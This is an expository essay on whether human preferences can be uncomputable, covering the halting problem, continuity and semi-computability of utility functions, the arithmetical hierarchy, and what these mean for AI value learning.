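# Could human preferences be uncomputable, and would value learning survive it?

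## What it means for a preference to be computable

A preference is computable, roughly, if a computer program could work out how well any course of events satisfies it. Some very simple preferences fail this test. In the usual example, a person can press a button on any day of an endless future. They value the future at 10 if they ever press the button, no matter when, and at minus 10 if they never do. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that no program, given the full record of such a future, could always work out which value is right, because no finite run of days without a press rules out a later press.

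People seem to have preferences with no time limit, such as that a cure arrive some day or that a language never die out. If these preferences really have no time limit, a machine that can only consider preferences a program can evaluate will never consider people's true preferences.

### Programs and the halting problem

"Program" here means a Turing machine, the idealized computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules, reads and writes symbols on a tape, and never runs out of tape or time. A Turing machine can do anything an ordinary computer can, so if no Turing machine can do a task, no computer built on the same principles can do it either.

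The best-known task of that kind is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Turing proved that no program gets this right in every case. Poonen (2012) sketches the proof in *Undecidable problems*. Every program is assigned a number, so that one program can serve as input to another. If some program D always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, H. Given the number of a program x, H would run D to find out whether x halts when its input is its own number. If D's answer was "halts", H would go into an endless loop; if it was "runs forever", H would stop. Given its own number, H would halt if and only if it did not halt, so D cannot exist.

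If a program eventually stops, anyone can find that out by running it and waiting. But no program can determine, in every case, whether a program will run forever.

### Histories, utilities and value learning

In decision theory, a history is a complete record of what happens, step by step, possibly without end, and a prefix is a finite opening part of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write a history as a string that alternates between the agent's actions and its percepts, which are what it observes after each action. A utility function gives each history a number, higher for histories the agent prefers. For the button, only the presses matter, so a string of 0s and 1s is enough. The history 0001000…, with a press on day four, is worth 10, and 0000000… is worth minus 10.

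Because an agent doesn't know in advance which history will occur, it ranks its options by expected utility, the average utility over possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. If the person assigns probability p to pressing the button at some time, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is 8 when p = 0.9.

Value learning means designing a machine to infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices or their verdicts on examples, and to act on what it infers. It is attractive because nobody has managed to write human values down as a formula. In most of the theory of learning agents, the agent maximizes an external reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter want to allow a wider range of goals, partly because AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, may require a utility function that a user can specify. A value learner has to choose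 from a set of candidate utility functions, called its hypothesis class, and the usual methods assume that a program can evaluate every candidate.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that human preferences are uncomputable can mean three different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Calling a person's preferences uncomputable can mean that no program reproduces the person's choices, which is a claim about behavior. The claim has to cover what the person would choose across an unlimited range of possible situations, because a person makes only finitely many choices in a lifetime, and a program can list those.

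Calling a preference uncomputable can also mean that no program evaluates the person's utility function. In Demski's definition, a program evaluates the function if it takes in a history and a requested accuracy, prints a fraction within that accuracy of the true utility, and halts. No program can do this for the button preference, but the behavior of someone who has it may be trivial to reproduce. In Demski's example, the agent gives some probability to never pressing, and its estimate of its prospects falls with each day it waits. It therefore presses at once, and a one-line program would do the same. Still, it is easy to infer uncomputable choices from uncomputable utilities. Demski reports that people in his circle find it natural to say that uncomputable human utilities would make no sense unless the brain were uncomputable.

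Finally, the utility may be easy to compute even when no program can always find the best action. Consider an agent that receives a program each morning, declares whether it halts, and earns a payment for each correct answer. Its utility is the sum of the payments in the record, with later ones counting for less so that the total stays finite. Yet an agent that always chose the better answer would be solving the halting problem. The essay *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* generalizes this example. A perfectly rational agent offered a higher payoff for the correct choice between "yes" and "no" would correctly answer any such question with a fixed answer. Since no program can do this, the essay concludes that every program that implements a decision theory must choose wrongly in some case.

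That conclusion depends on a demanding standard of rationality. If an agent only has to do well by its own uncertain estimates, it can give a program a 70 percent chance of halting and answer "halts", and nobody would call it irrational for losing some of its bets. Standard probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, so it would have to be extended to account for such estimates. The example also requires whoever pays the agent to know all the right answers, which no program could do either.

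Some planning problems are uncomputable even when rewards don't come from an all-knowing source. Suppose a world has finitely many states, and each action changes the state at random according to known odds. A planner that observes nothing along the way wants a sequence of actions that reaches a goal with at least a certain probability. Checking any one finite sequence takes only arithmetic. But sequences can be of any length, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that no program can tell, for every such world, whether a good enough sequence exists. Letting the planner see part of the state does not help in general. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) builds on that result and proves that no program can always decide whether some limited set of observations would let the planner meet a target in such a partly visible world, called a partially observable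 Markov decision process (POMDP).

These planners have no deadline, which is also why the button problem is hard. The difficulty mostly goes away if later events count for less and less and a program can simulate the world. Then, with finitely many options at each step, a search that looks far enough ahead can find an action as close to the best as required.

Sometimes there is no best action. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can claim a single reward on any day it chooses, and the reward on day t is 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more day always gives a slightly larger reward, but never claiming gives nothing. A more powerful computer would not help, because the problem comes from the preference itself.

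### Slow, unknown and indeterminate

A task can be computable but impossible in practice. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page records a six-state Turing machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps and then stops. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. No physical computer will ever complete the run. A preference that depended on what the machine leaves on its tape would still be computable, because the machine eventually stops, but it would be useless as a guide to action.

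A small change to a question can determine whether a program can always answer it. Suppose an agent that sees only part of its world wants to bring its chance of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to certainty. No program can always tell whether that is possible, even if the agent is limited to a finite memory of any size, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). If its memory is capped at a small size, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) places the question in a class of problems that a program can solve by trying out possibilities, though no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

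A question can also be unanswered without being uncomputable. For example, no one knows whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. Finding out would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which is about what happens when a simple rule is applied repeatedly to a whole number. That mathematicians don't yet know the answer for this one machine is no reason to think it is beyond the reach of every program.

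An uncomputable preference can still be precise. The button preference gives every history an exact value, and anyone can state its rule in a sentence. Unsettled preferences are a different problem. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately. If he is right, there may be pairs of futures between which a person has no settled preference, and then there is no correct number for a program to compute. So evidence that people are inconsistent or cannot make up their minds does not show that their preferences are uncomputable. It raises the prior question of whether they have a utility function.

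### Undecidable problems and unprovable statements

Poonen distinguishes two senses of "undecidable" in mathematics. A family of yes-or-no questions, such as the halting problem, is undecidable when no single program answers every question in it correctly. A single statement is undecidable when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Only the second sense depends on the axioms, and stronger axioms may settle the statement.

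The two are connected, though. Suppose a program can list the axioms and translate each question in the family into a statement, such that a proof of the statement guarantees "yes" and a refutation guarantees "no". If the axioms settled every one of these statements, a program could answer any question by generating all possible proofs until it found a proof or refutation of the matching statement. So an undecidable family always contains statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many, because a program could look up the answers to finitely many exceptions in a list.

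Some of these statements concern small programs. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine that searches through every proof in ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent and sound, the machine never halts, and ZF cannot prove that it never halts. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson needed 7,910 states for a machine with this property. By October 21, 2026, the smallest known example had 215.

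A decidable family of questions can include one whose true answer is unprovable. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studies a square grid of quantum particles in which every neighboring pair interacts by the same rule. The grid is "frustration-free" if one state of the whole grid minimizes the energy of every interaction at once, and the question is whether a given rule makes grids of every size frustration-free. For particles of a fixed complexity, Shiraishi proves that there is a finite grid size such that any rule that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size. A program that checks that one size therefore gives the correct answer for every rule. But Shiraishi also constructs a rule that is frustration-free at every size exactly if ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own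 consistency, so it cannot prove that this rule is frustration-free at every size.

Both results hold because we can know that a decisive size exists without knowing what it is. No program can compute the size from the complexity of the particles, and for the particles in the unprovable example, ZFC cannot prove that any particular number is large enough. Likewise, a preference is computable if a suitable program exists, even if nobody has found that program or can prove that it is the right one.

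### Why uncomputability needs infinitely many cases

A single yes-or-no question is therefore never undecidable in the sense that concerns programs. Poonen explains that one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported a claimed proof on November 20, 2026. A sound proof would show which program is correct, but that program was already correct when the conjecture was made.

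Suppose someone wants to be right about whether the 215-state machine halts. A history is worth 10 if they give the true answer by a certain day, and minus 10 otherwise. One program awards the 10 for "halts" and another awards it for "never halts". One of these programs evaluates the person's utility exactly, so the preference is computable, even though ZF, if sound, cannot prove which program is the right one.

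The same is true of any finite number of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, gives the general argument: n yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ possible lists of answers, each list is a program, and one list is correct. If the world were sure to end within a year, and all that mattered were the days on which someone pressed the button, there would be 2³⁶⁵ histories to sort into good and bad, a number with 110 digits. The table would not fit in the universe, but it would be finite, so any way of sorting the histories, however arbitrary, would be computable.

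The utility function for the button preference has to assign a value to each of infinitely many histories, so the preference is not a counterexample, even though "does anyone ever press it?" is one question. A critical review of Demski's essay shows the link with halting by letting a program control the button. Suppose the program presses the button on the day it halts. Each program then generates a history worth 10 if the program halts and minus 10 if it does not. Anyone who could evaluate all of those histories from the programs that generate them could solve the halting problem.

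*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an earlier discussion of the button puzzle, includes a question that makes it harder for people to admit that their concerns have a horizon, an admission that might seem to make the whole issue disappear. Is there a time t such that a wonderful human civilization that dies after t steps would be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely? If someone can name such a t, a program may be able to evaluate their preference from a long enough prefix. Someone who sincerely answers that no t would do has a preference with the same feature as the one in the button puzzle, because no prefix, however long, distinguishes a civilization that lasts indefinitely from one that dies later.

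## Computable, semi-computable and limit-computable utilities

A program must stop to give an answer, so it can read only a finite prefix of an infinite history. If no finite prefix distinguishes a civilization that lasts forever from one that eventually dies, no program can distinguish them either. This limit settles most questions about which utilities are computable. It also separates preferences that are only slightly uncomputable from those that are much more so.

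### Why a computable utility must be continuous

Computability can also be defined through bounds, as de Blanc does in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), instead of through a program that halts with a close enough answer. One program takes a prefix and prints a lower bound on the utility of every history that begins with it, and another prints an upper bound. Both bounds must converge to the true utility as the prefix grows. To compute the utility to a given accuracy, one reads more of the history until the two bounds are that close together.

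No program can evaluate the button preference. Suppose one could, and we run it on the history 0000…, in which nobody ever presses, with a requested accuracy of 1. The true value is minus 10, so the program must print a number between minus 11 and minus 9 and halt. By then it has read finitely many days, say the first n. If we then run it on a history with zeros through day n and a press on day n + 1, it reads the same symbols, takes the same steps and prints the same number. But this second history is worth 10, so the answer is wrong by at least 19.

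This argument depends on how much of the history a device can read, not on its computing power. Even a device that could solve the halting problem would fail if it received the history day by day and had to answer after finitely many days. It would succeed if it received the program that generates the history, because it could then determine whether a search for the first press ever halts.

The same reasoning applies to any computable utility. When the program runs on a history with a requested accuracy of ε/2, it reads the first n symbols, for some n, and prints an answer. Every history with the same first n symbols gets the same answer, which must be within ε/2 of that history's true value, so the values of all these histories are within ε of one another. A computable utility is therefore continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have values as close as one likes. The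 button preference is discontinuous only at the history 0000…, because later days stop mattering once someone has pressed the button, but that one discontinuity makes it uncomputable.

This kind of continuity differs from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which is about gambles. Roughly, the axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who ranks gambles by the expected value of the button utility satisfies the axiom, even though the utility is discontinuous.

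A continuous utility can still be uncomputable. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a press on day t adds 2⁻ᵗ to the value of a history if program t halts and nothing otherwise. This utility is continuous because everything after day t can change the total by at most 2⁻ᵗ. A history whose only press comes on day t is worth 2⁻ᵗ if program t halts and 0 otherwise, so anyone who could evaluate such histories accurately could solve the halting problem. A short prefix of a history contains nearly all the relevant events, but the difficulty is working out their value.

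### One horizon for all histories

Continuity alone allows the number of steps that must be read for a given accuracy to vary from one history to another, but this number is bounded if each step has only finitely many possible symbols. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) study which goals an agent can learn to pursue by trial and error. They call a goal uniformly continuous if for every accuracy ε there is a single horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. They note that the space of histories is compact, so every continuous goal is uniformly continuous by the Heine–Cantor theorem.

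For a computable utility, we can prove directly that the horizon is finite. At any fixed accuracy, the prefixes after which the program evaluating the utility is still reading form a tree. Each prefix has only finitely many immediate continuations, so if the tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path (Kőnig's lemma). The program would never halt on the history along that path. But a program that evaluates the utility halts on every history, so the tree is finite, and its depth gives the horizon. A program can find the horizon by growing the tree until every branch has ended.

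For anyone whose utility is computable, a wonderful civilization that dies after t steps can be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. However strictly they interpret "almost", some t works, and a program can calculate one.

Both the single horizon and this answer depend on having finitely many symbols. Suppose the first observation can be any whole number n, and the preference depends only on whether someone presses the button on day n. This preference is computable, because a program can read n, read on to day n and answer, but no single horizon covers every n.

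With finitely many symbols, a computable utility must also be bounded, because there are only finitely many prefixes of length H and any two histories that share one have about the same value. So the utility in the St. Petersburg paradox, which *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* mentions alongside the button, is not computable. In that game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the payoff is 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The payoffs have no upper bound, whatever value the history with no tails receives.

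The usual way to give a utility a horizon is to discount later rewards. If the reward at step t is r_t and the discount factor is γ, the utility of a history is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be 0.99. The largest possible total is then 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. After the first H steps, the remaining rewards can add at most 100 × 0.99ᴴ. For an error of no more than 1 percent of the maximum total, which is 1, we need 0.99ᴴ ≤ 0.01. That gives

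H ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

so the horizon is 459 steps. If each step is a day, everything that happens after about fifteen months counts, all together, for at most 1 percent of the maximum. An error of 0.1 percent takes 688 steps. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, needs 4,603 steps for an error of 1 percent.

The weights don't have to shrink by a constant factor. Weights of 1/t² would also give a computable utility, but the horizon would grow much faster as the required accuracy increases. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that assign values to infinite runs of a computer system, and calls a rule "discounting" if, for every accuracy, a single horizon works for all runs. Every computable utility over finitely many symbols is therefore discounting in this sense, whether or not its definition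 contains a discount factor.

### Approaching the value from one side

A program can compute the button preference in the limit. It prints minus 10, reads the history day by day, and changes its answer to 10 if it finds a press. It ends up with the right answer on every history, but on the history 0000… it can never confirm that its answer is final.

A utility is lower semi-computable if a program can approximate it from below. In Wyeth and Hutter's definition, the program takes a history and a whole number k, and prints an estimate after reading only a finite part of the history. As k increases, the estimates never decrease, and they converge to the true utility. Each estimate is a lower bound on the history's utility, but there is no indication of how much higher the true value might be.

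An upper semi-computable utility can be approximated from above, by estimates that never go up. An example is the wish that a language never die out, assuming that a dead language can't be revived. A program can print 10 for as long as the language has speakers and change to minus 10 when the last one dies. If the language dies, that can be confirmed on the day it happens, but there is never a day when it can be confirmed that the language has survived forever.

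A utility is computable if one program can approach it from below and another from above, because one can run both programs until their estimates are close enough together and then output a number between them.

Boker and colleagues describe the same asymmetry with an imaginary monitor that watches a history unfold and tries to reject claims about its value. A utility is lower semicontinuous if the monitor eventually rejects every false claim of the form "the value is at most v", and upper semicontinuous if it eventually rejects every false claim of the form "the value is at least v". All lower semi-computable utilities are lower semicontinuous. Under a lower semicontinuous utility, if two histories agree for long enough, the second can be far better than the first but not far worse. How long they must agree may depend on the first history.

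Their examples come from a system that receives and grants requests. Once a request has waited five clock ticks, the claim that the longest wait is at most four is false, whatever happens later. The monitor can therefore reject any bound that is too low, and a program can approach the longest wait from below. For a utility, the direction also depends on what people want. They usually want the longest wait to be short, so their utility falls as the longest wait rises, and a program can approach that utility only from above.

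### Guesses that settle without a signal

Many wishes combine something that should happen with something that shouldn't. Suppose someone wants researchers to find a cure and wants it never to be lost, and that a lost cure can't be recovered. A history is worth 10 if both wishes come true and minus 10 otherwise. A program can print minus 10 until the discovery, then 10, and then minus 10 again if the cure is lost. Its answer changes at most twice, so it always settles on the right value.

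No program can approximate this utility only from above or only from below. A history very similar to one without a cure can be much better, because the cure may be discovered later, and a history very similar to one in which the cure survives forever can be much worse, because the cure may be lost later. The utility is limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses converge to it on every history, but without any signal that they have settled. Every semi-computable utility is also limit-computable. But an estimate from below guarantees that the utility is at least that high, while a guess that only converges in the limit guarantees nothing, since any finite number of guesses can be wrong.

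Some utilities are not even limit-computable. Suppose a history is worth 10 if someone presses the button infinitely often and minus 10 if they press it only finitely many times. For any program, we can construct a history on which its guesses don't converge to the right value. The history starts with a press every day. If that continued forever, the value would be 10, so to converge to the right value the program must eventually guess above 5. When it does, the presses stop. If they never resumed, the value would be minus 10, so the program must eventually guess below minus 5. Daily presses then resume until the next guess above 5, and the history keeps switching in this way. It contains infinitely many presses and is worth 10, but the program's guesses keep alternating between above 5 and below minus 5 and never converge.

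Again, more computing power would not help, because the construction works against any rule for guessing from prefixes. It also applies to many other preferences. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, call a goal prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite opening part of a history never changes whether the history meets the goal. Suppose a utility is prefix-independent in the same sense and gives two histories, a and b, different values. After any prefix, one can continue with a until the program's guess is close to the value of a, then with b until the guess is close to the value of b, and keep alternating, so that the guesses never converge. A preference that ignores every finite opening part is therefore either indifferent between all histories or not limit-computable.

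Long-run average reward is the best-known preference of this kind. The running averages can serve as the program's guesses if they converge, but they do not always converge. If the rewards come in blocks that double in length, with one reward of 1, then two of 0, then four of 1, and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. One can value such a history at the lowest level to which the averages keep returning (the limit inferior, or lim inf) or the highest (the limit superior, or lim sup). Both choices are prefix-independent, so neither is limit-computable. Boker and colleagues give a similar example, the long-run average time that requests wait. Their monitor can never reject any claim that this average is at least v, or at most v, because every value remains possible after every prefix.

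### Levels of difficulty

Logicians rank goals by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for every". The first level includes "there is a day with a press", which is in the class Σ₁, and "every day is without a press", which is in Π₁, the class that starts with "for every". "For every day there is a later day with a press" defines "infinitely often" and belongs to Π₂. "There is a day after which every day has a press" belongs to Σ₂.

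In the arithmetical hierarchy, a program must be able to check the condition that remains once all the days in the definition have been named. The Borel hierarchy requires only that this condition depend on a prefix of the history. Its first level contains the open goals, where some prefix of every successful history guarantees success, and the closed goals, where some prefix of every failed history guarantees failure. The utility that rewarded presses according to which programs halt is continuous, so it is as simple as possible by the Borel measure, but it is not computable, so it does not have the lowest rank in the arithmetical hierarchy.

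For a utility with many possible values, we can classify goals such as "be worth more than v" in the same way. If the utility is lower semi-computable, each of these goals is in Σ₁, because a program that keeps raising its estimate of a history's worth will eventually pass v if the history is worth more than v. If the utility is computable, "be worth less than v" is also in Σ₁. If the utility is limit-computable, both goals are in Σ₂, because a history meets the goal exactly when there is a margin and a stage after which every guess stays on the right side of v by at least that margin. The levels in the table refer to goals of this kind, and Δ₂ contains the goals that are in both Σ₂ and Π₂.

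| Preference | Class of utility | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much discounted reward as possible | Computable | Σ₁ for both "more than v" and "less than v" | A long enough prefix fixes the value to any accuracy |
| Someone presses the button at some time | Lower semi-computable | Σ₁, open | One press settles the matter |
| A language never dies out | Upper semi-computable | Π₁, closed | One death settles the matter |
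| Researchers find a cure and nobody ever loses it | Limit-computable | Δ₂ | The right guess changes at most twice |
| Someone presses the button infinitely often | Not limit-computable | Π₂ | For every day there must be a later press |
| Every request is eventually granted | Not limit-computable | Π₂ | For every request there must be a later grant |
| From some day on, someone presses every day | Not limit-computable | Σ₂ | There must be a day after which no day fails |
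| As high a long-run average reward as possible | Not limit-computable | Second or third | The level depends on the kind of limit and the threshold |

The entry for granted requests is a little surprising, because each request on its own is no harder to judge than the original button puzzle. The difficulty comes from allowing unlimited requests. To defeat a program, one can make a request and leave it waiting until the program guesses failure, then grant it and make no more requests until the program guesses success, then start again.

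Bose and colleagues write out the definitions for goals about long-run averages. The lim inf of the averages is greater than 0 if there is a margin 1/m and a day i such that the running average is at least 1/m on every later day. Two "there is" conditions in a row count as one, so this goal is in Σ₂. The lim sup is at least 0 if, for every margin 1/m and every day i, the average is at least −1/m on some later day, so this goal is in Π₂. The lim inf is at least 0 if, for every margin 1/m, there is a day after which the average stays above −1/m. This is a third-level definition, although the goal differs from the first only in allowing the lim inf to equal 0.

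### Would a different description of the world help?

In the comments under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a user called zulupineapple suggested replacing the day-by-day history with a model that has only two worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed". A program can evaluate the button preference in that model with a two-line table. Demski replied that two worlds are too few to represent the agent's observations, since the agent observes only whether someone presses the button on a given day. He also added a daily reward to the example, so that the agent wants as much discounted reward as possible, provided that someone eventually presses the button.

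Replying to another user, Decius, Demski considered putting a symbol in front of the history, 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. The preference can then be computed from the first symbol alone. But the string 1000… describes no world, because its first symbol indicates that someone presses the button and the rest of the string contains no press. Demski challenged Decius to propose a language that makes the preference computable, describes every world and has no invalid descriptions.

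Taken literally, the challenge is easy to meet by declaring that 1000… is a second name for the history whose only press is on day one. But then a program can no longer determine what happened on day one, because after reading a 1 and a long run of zeros, it can't distinguish the special string from an ordinary description of a history with a much later press.

No language with finitely many symbols can meet Demski's conditions and also let a program read off the events of any given day. Suppose one did. For each n, take a description of the history whose only press is on day n. By compactness, there is a description d such that every finite prefix of d is shared by infinitely many of these descriptions. A program that evaluates the utility reads only a finite prefix of d, so it must give d the same value as the descriptions that share that prefix, which is 10. A program that looks up a particular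 day in d also reads only a finite prefix, and infinitely many descriptions with that prefix have their press on a later day, so the program finds no press on the day it looks up. Since this holds for every day, d describes a history in which nobody ever presses, which is worth minus 10, a contradiction. The button preference is therefore uncomputable in every language with finitely many symbols that lets a program look up what happened on each day.

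### The machine that pays if it halts

Another user, orthonormal, argued in the same comments that computability is too strong a condition and that "enumerable" would be better. In orthonormal's example, you are about to see the source code of a running machine, and the world gains 2 units of utility if the machine eventually halts. Orthonormal found this easier to reason about than the button puzzle, but no program can evaluate the utility for every machine.

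The user AlexMennen replied that it isn't clear what "enumerable" means for a function whose values are real numbers. It could mean that a program lists all the fractions below the true value, which is lower semi-computability. That would cover the example, but AlexMennen objected that if a machine can create utility by halting, it can presumably destroy utility by halting too, and then the function is no longer enumerable in this sense. AlexMennen concluded that orthonormal's reasoning leads to limit-computability, but did not agree that we should obviously accept such utilities as valid.

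The objection to "enumerable" is right, because a standard for preferences should not depend on their direction.

A class of utilities that includes the wish for a machine to halt should also include the wish for it to run forever, since reversing a preference only changes the sign of the utility. Limit-computable utilities meet this requirement because a program can flip the sign of its guesses. Their sums are also limit-computable, which covers a person with several wishes of different kinds. But limit-computability excludes wishes for recurrence, such as that people never stop making new music, and these seem no stranger than the wish for a cure. Anyone who gives up computability because it excludes sensible preferences has the same reason to give up limit-computability.

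Orthonormal had a different standard in mind, based on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute for longer. A logical inductor could produce a series of utility estimates for each machine. If the machine halts, the estimates reach the correct value. If it doesn't, they converge to some value in the permitted range, and machines that are easily proved to have the same output end up with the same estimate. The estimates for a machine that never halts may converge to a wrong value, whereas the cruder rule of assuming that every machine runs forever until it is seen to halt leads to the correct value in every case. The inductor's advantage is that its intermediate estimates take account of what it has proved so far, and an agent has to act on intermediate estimates.

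AlexMennen then pointed out that the example combines a function eval, which takes a machine to its outcome, with a function U, which takes an outcome to its utility. A slight generalization of Rice's theorem shows that they can't both be computable if the utility of every machine depends only on what the machine does. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The generalization is that a computable function from programs to real numbers must be constant if it depends only on their behavior.

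The proof shows that any exception would solve the halting problem. Suppose a computable function F depends only on behavior and gives different values to two programs. At least one of them, A, must have a different value from a program that runs forever and does nothing. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P silently and then, if P halts, does whatever A does. If P halts, Q behaves like A, so F(Q) = F(A). If P runs forever, Q also runs forever and does nothing, so F(Q) is the value of doing nothing. Calculating F(Q) to within a third of the difference between these two values would therefore reveal whether P halts, and no program can determine this for every P.

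The two commenters disagreed about which function should be uncomputable. Orthonormal counted "does not halt" as a possible outcome, which makes U easy to compute but eval uncomputable. AlexMennen preferred to keep eval computable and represent a run that never halts as a limit of partial information, much as a history is the limit of its prefixes. But a utility that rewards halting is then discontinuous, for the same reason that the button preference is.

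AlexMennen also asked why anyone would want to assign utilities to Turing machines. Orthonormal answered with the example of an agent outside a universe, each of whose actions sets that universe running a particular program. Such an agent should find it easier to judge how much it likes an outcome than to work out which actions lead to it. Similarly, a person can check who has won a finished game of Go far more easily than they can find a winning move. But Go with a limit on the length of games is finite, so a program could in principle do both tasks. When programs may run forever, the agent needs the utility of each program it could set running, and by Rice's theorem no program can compute that, whether the uncomputable function is the one from actions to outcomes or the one from outcomes to utilities.

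## Whether a computable brain can have uncomputable preferences

Many people would reject the button preference because they think no human could have it. Preferences come from brains, and a computer could in principle simulate a brain, so it seems a computer could work out anything a person prefers. Demski found this view common among the people around him, and he puts the challenge as a question in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*: "what would it even mean for a computable agent to have non-computable preferences?"

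### The argument from the brain

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A program can simulate a human brain to any accuracy.
2. A person's brain fixes what the person prefers.
3. Whatever a computable system fixes is computable.

If all three are true, human preferences are computable.

Physics gives the first premise some support. *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (Elwes, 2012) includes a mathematician's account of a proof about charged point particles, which are roughly what brains are made of. The proof shows that under Schrödinger's equation, which governs how quantum states change, the particles' state at any later time is a computable function of their initial state. But according to the same passage, nobody knows which quantum states correspond to definite mental states, and the whole idea could turn out to be ambiguous. Syropoulos, in *The Limits of Computation*, is more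 doubtful because he thinks we do not know where the limits of computability lie.

The best-known attack on the first premise comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. For any consistent program that proves theorems of arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a true statement that the program cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician can't be that program or any other. The standard objection is that the mathematician knows only that if the program is consistent, the statement is true. The program can prove this too, and nobody knows whether a program as complicated as a human brain would be consistent. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, makes a similar argument using Turing machines directly and concludes that some physical processes are not computable,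 but he also has to assume that human reasoning is sound in a weak sense. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) describes the theorems of Gödel and Turing as limits on infallible logic and infallible computation, and mathematicians are fallible. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have refuted the first premise without showing that anyone's preferences are uncomputable.

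A perfect simulation isn't enough to establish the second premise. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). H starts by pressing B(0) and switches buttons each time an outside observer presses a third button, X. After many turns it shuts off. We can't infer H's preferences from this algorithm, even though it is complete. H might like pressing B(0) and be interfered with by X, it might like pressing B(1) and need X to be free to do so, or it might want to press whichever button X indicates. To choose between these descriptions, we have to assume something about how rational H is. If the same is true of people, a complete simulation of someone's brain might not determine what they prefer, and then there might be no definite preference for a program to compute.

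The third premise is false. Turing's definition of his machines is about a page long and determines whether each program halts, but no program can compute the answer for all of them. A finite thing can therefore determine infinitely many facts without providing any method for finding them. So even if a program reproduces everything a person does, there may be no program that evaluates their utility function.

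### Thinking about what one cannot compute

Mathematicians regularly think about uncomputable things. *Computation unlimited* (Conscious Entities, 2013) discusses an example that Ray Kurzweil uses, the busy beaver problem, which is to find, for a given n, the largest number of ones that any Turing machine with n states writes before it halts. People can understand this one-sentence definition, even though no program can give the answer for every n. The reason is easiest to see if we count steps instead of ones. If we could compute the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped.

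Computers have this ability too. Conscious Entities points out that they have found the answer for many particular values of n. A program can also store the definition and prove theorems about it.

A program can even have an uncomputable goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied in 2013. Each agent's goal is a statement in formal logic, and the agent acts only if it can prove that the action will make the statement true. For example, the statement might be "there is a day on which someone presses the button", and the agent might know that reaching out its arm today would press it. The agent proves that reaching out its arm would achieve the goal, then reaches out. Every step is a finite computation, although no program could always determine from the history whether the goal had come true.

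This example answers the argument that an agent cannot use a utility function it cannot evaluate. Demski mentions this argument and hopes readers will find it unconvincing. The agent uses its goal by reasoning about it, and never has to inspect and score an infinite history.

Suppose the button is broken. If the agent can observe presses, it will see that none has happened, give up its false assumption about its arm, and look for another way to press the button. This answers the objection that the agent really wants to find proofs, and that a program can check whether it has found one. An agent that only wanted proofs would have no reason to look for another way to press the button.

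A defender of the argument can still reply that every computable agent's behavior fits some computable utility function. One such function gives the agent a point each time it does what its program dictates, with later points counting for less, so the agent always gets the highest possible score. But a function like this exists for everything a program can simulate, including a thermostat, and it cannot represent a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. The function would still give Fred a perfect score. To say that he chose the wrong box, we have to consider what his thoughts were about, and thoughts can be about things that no program can compute.

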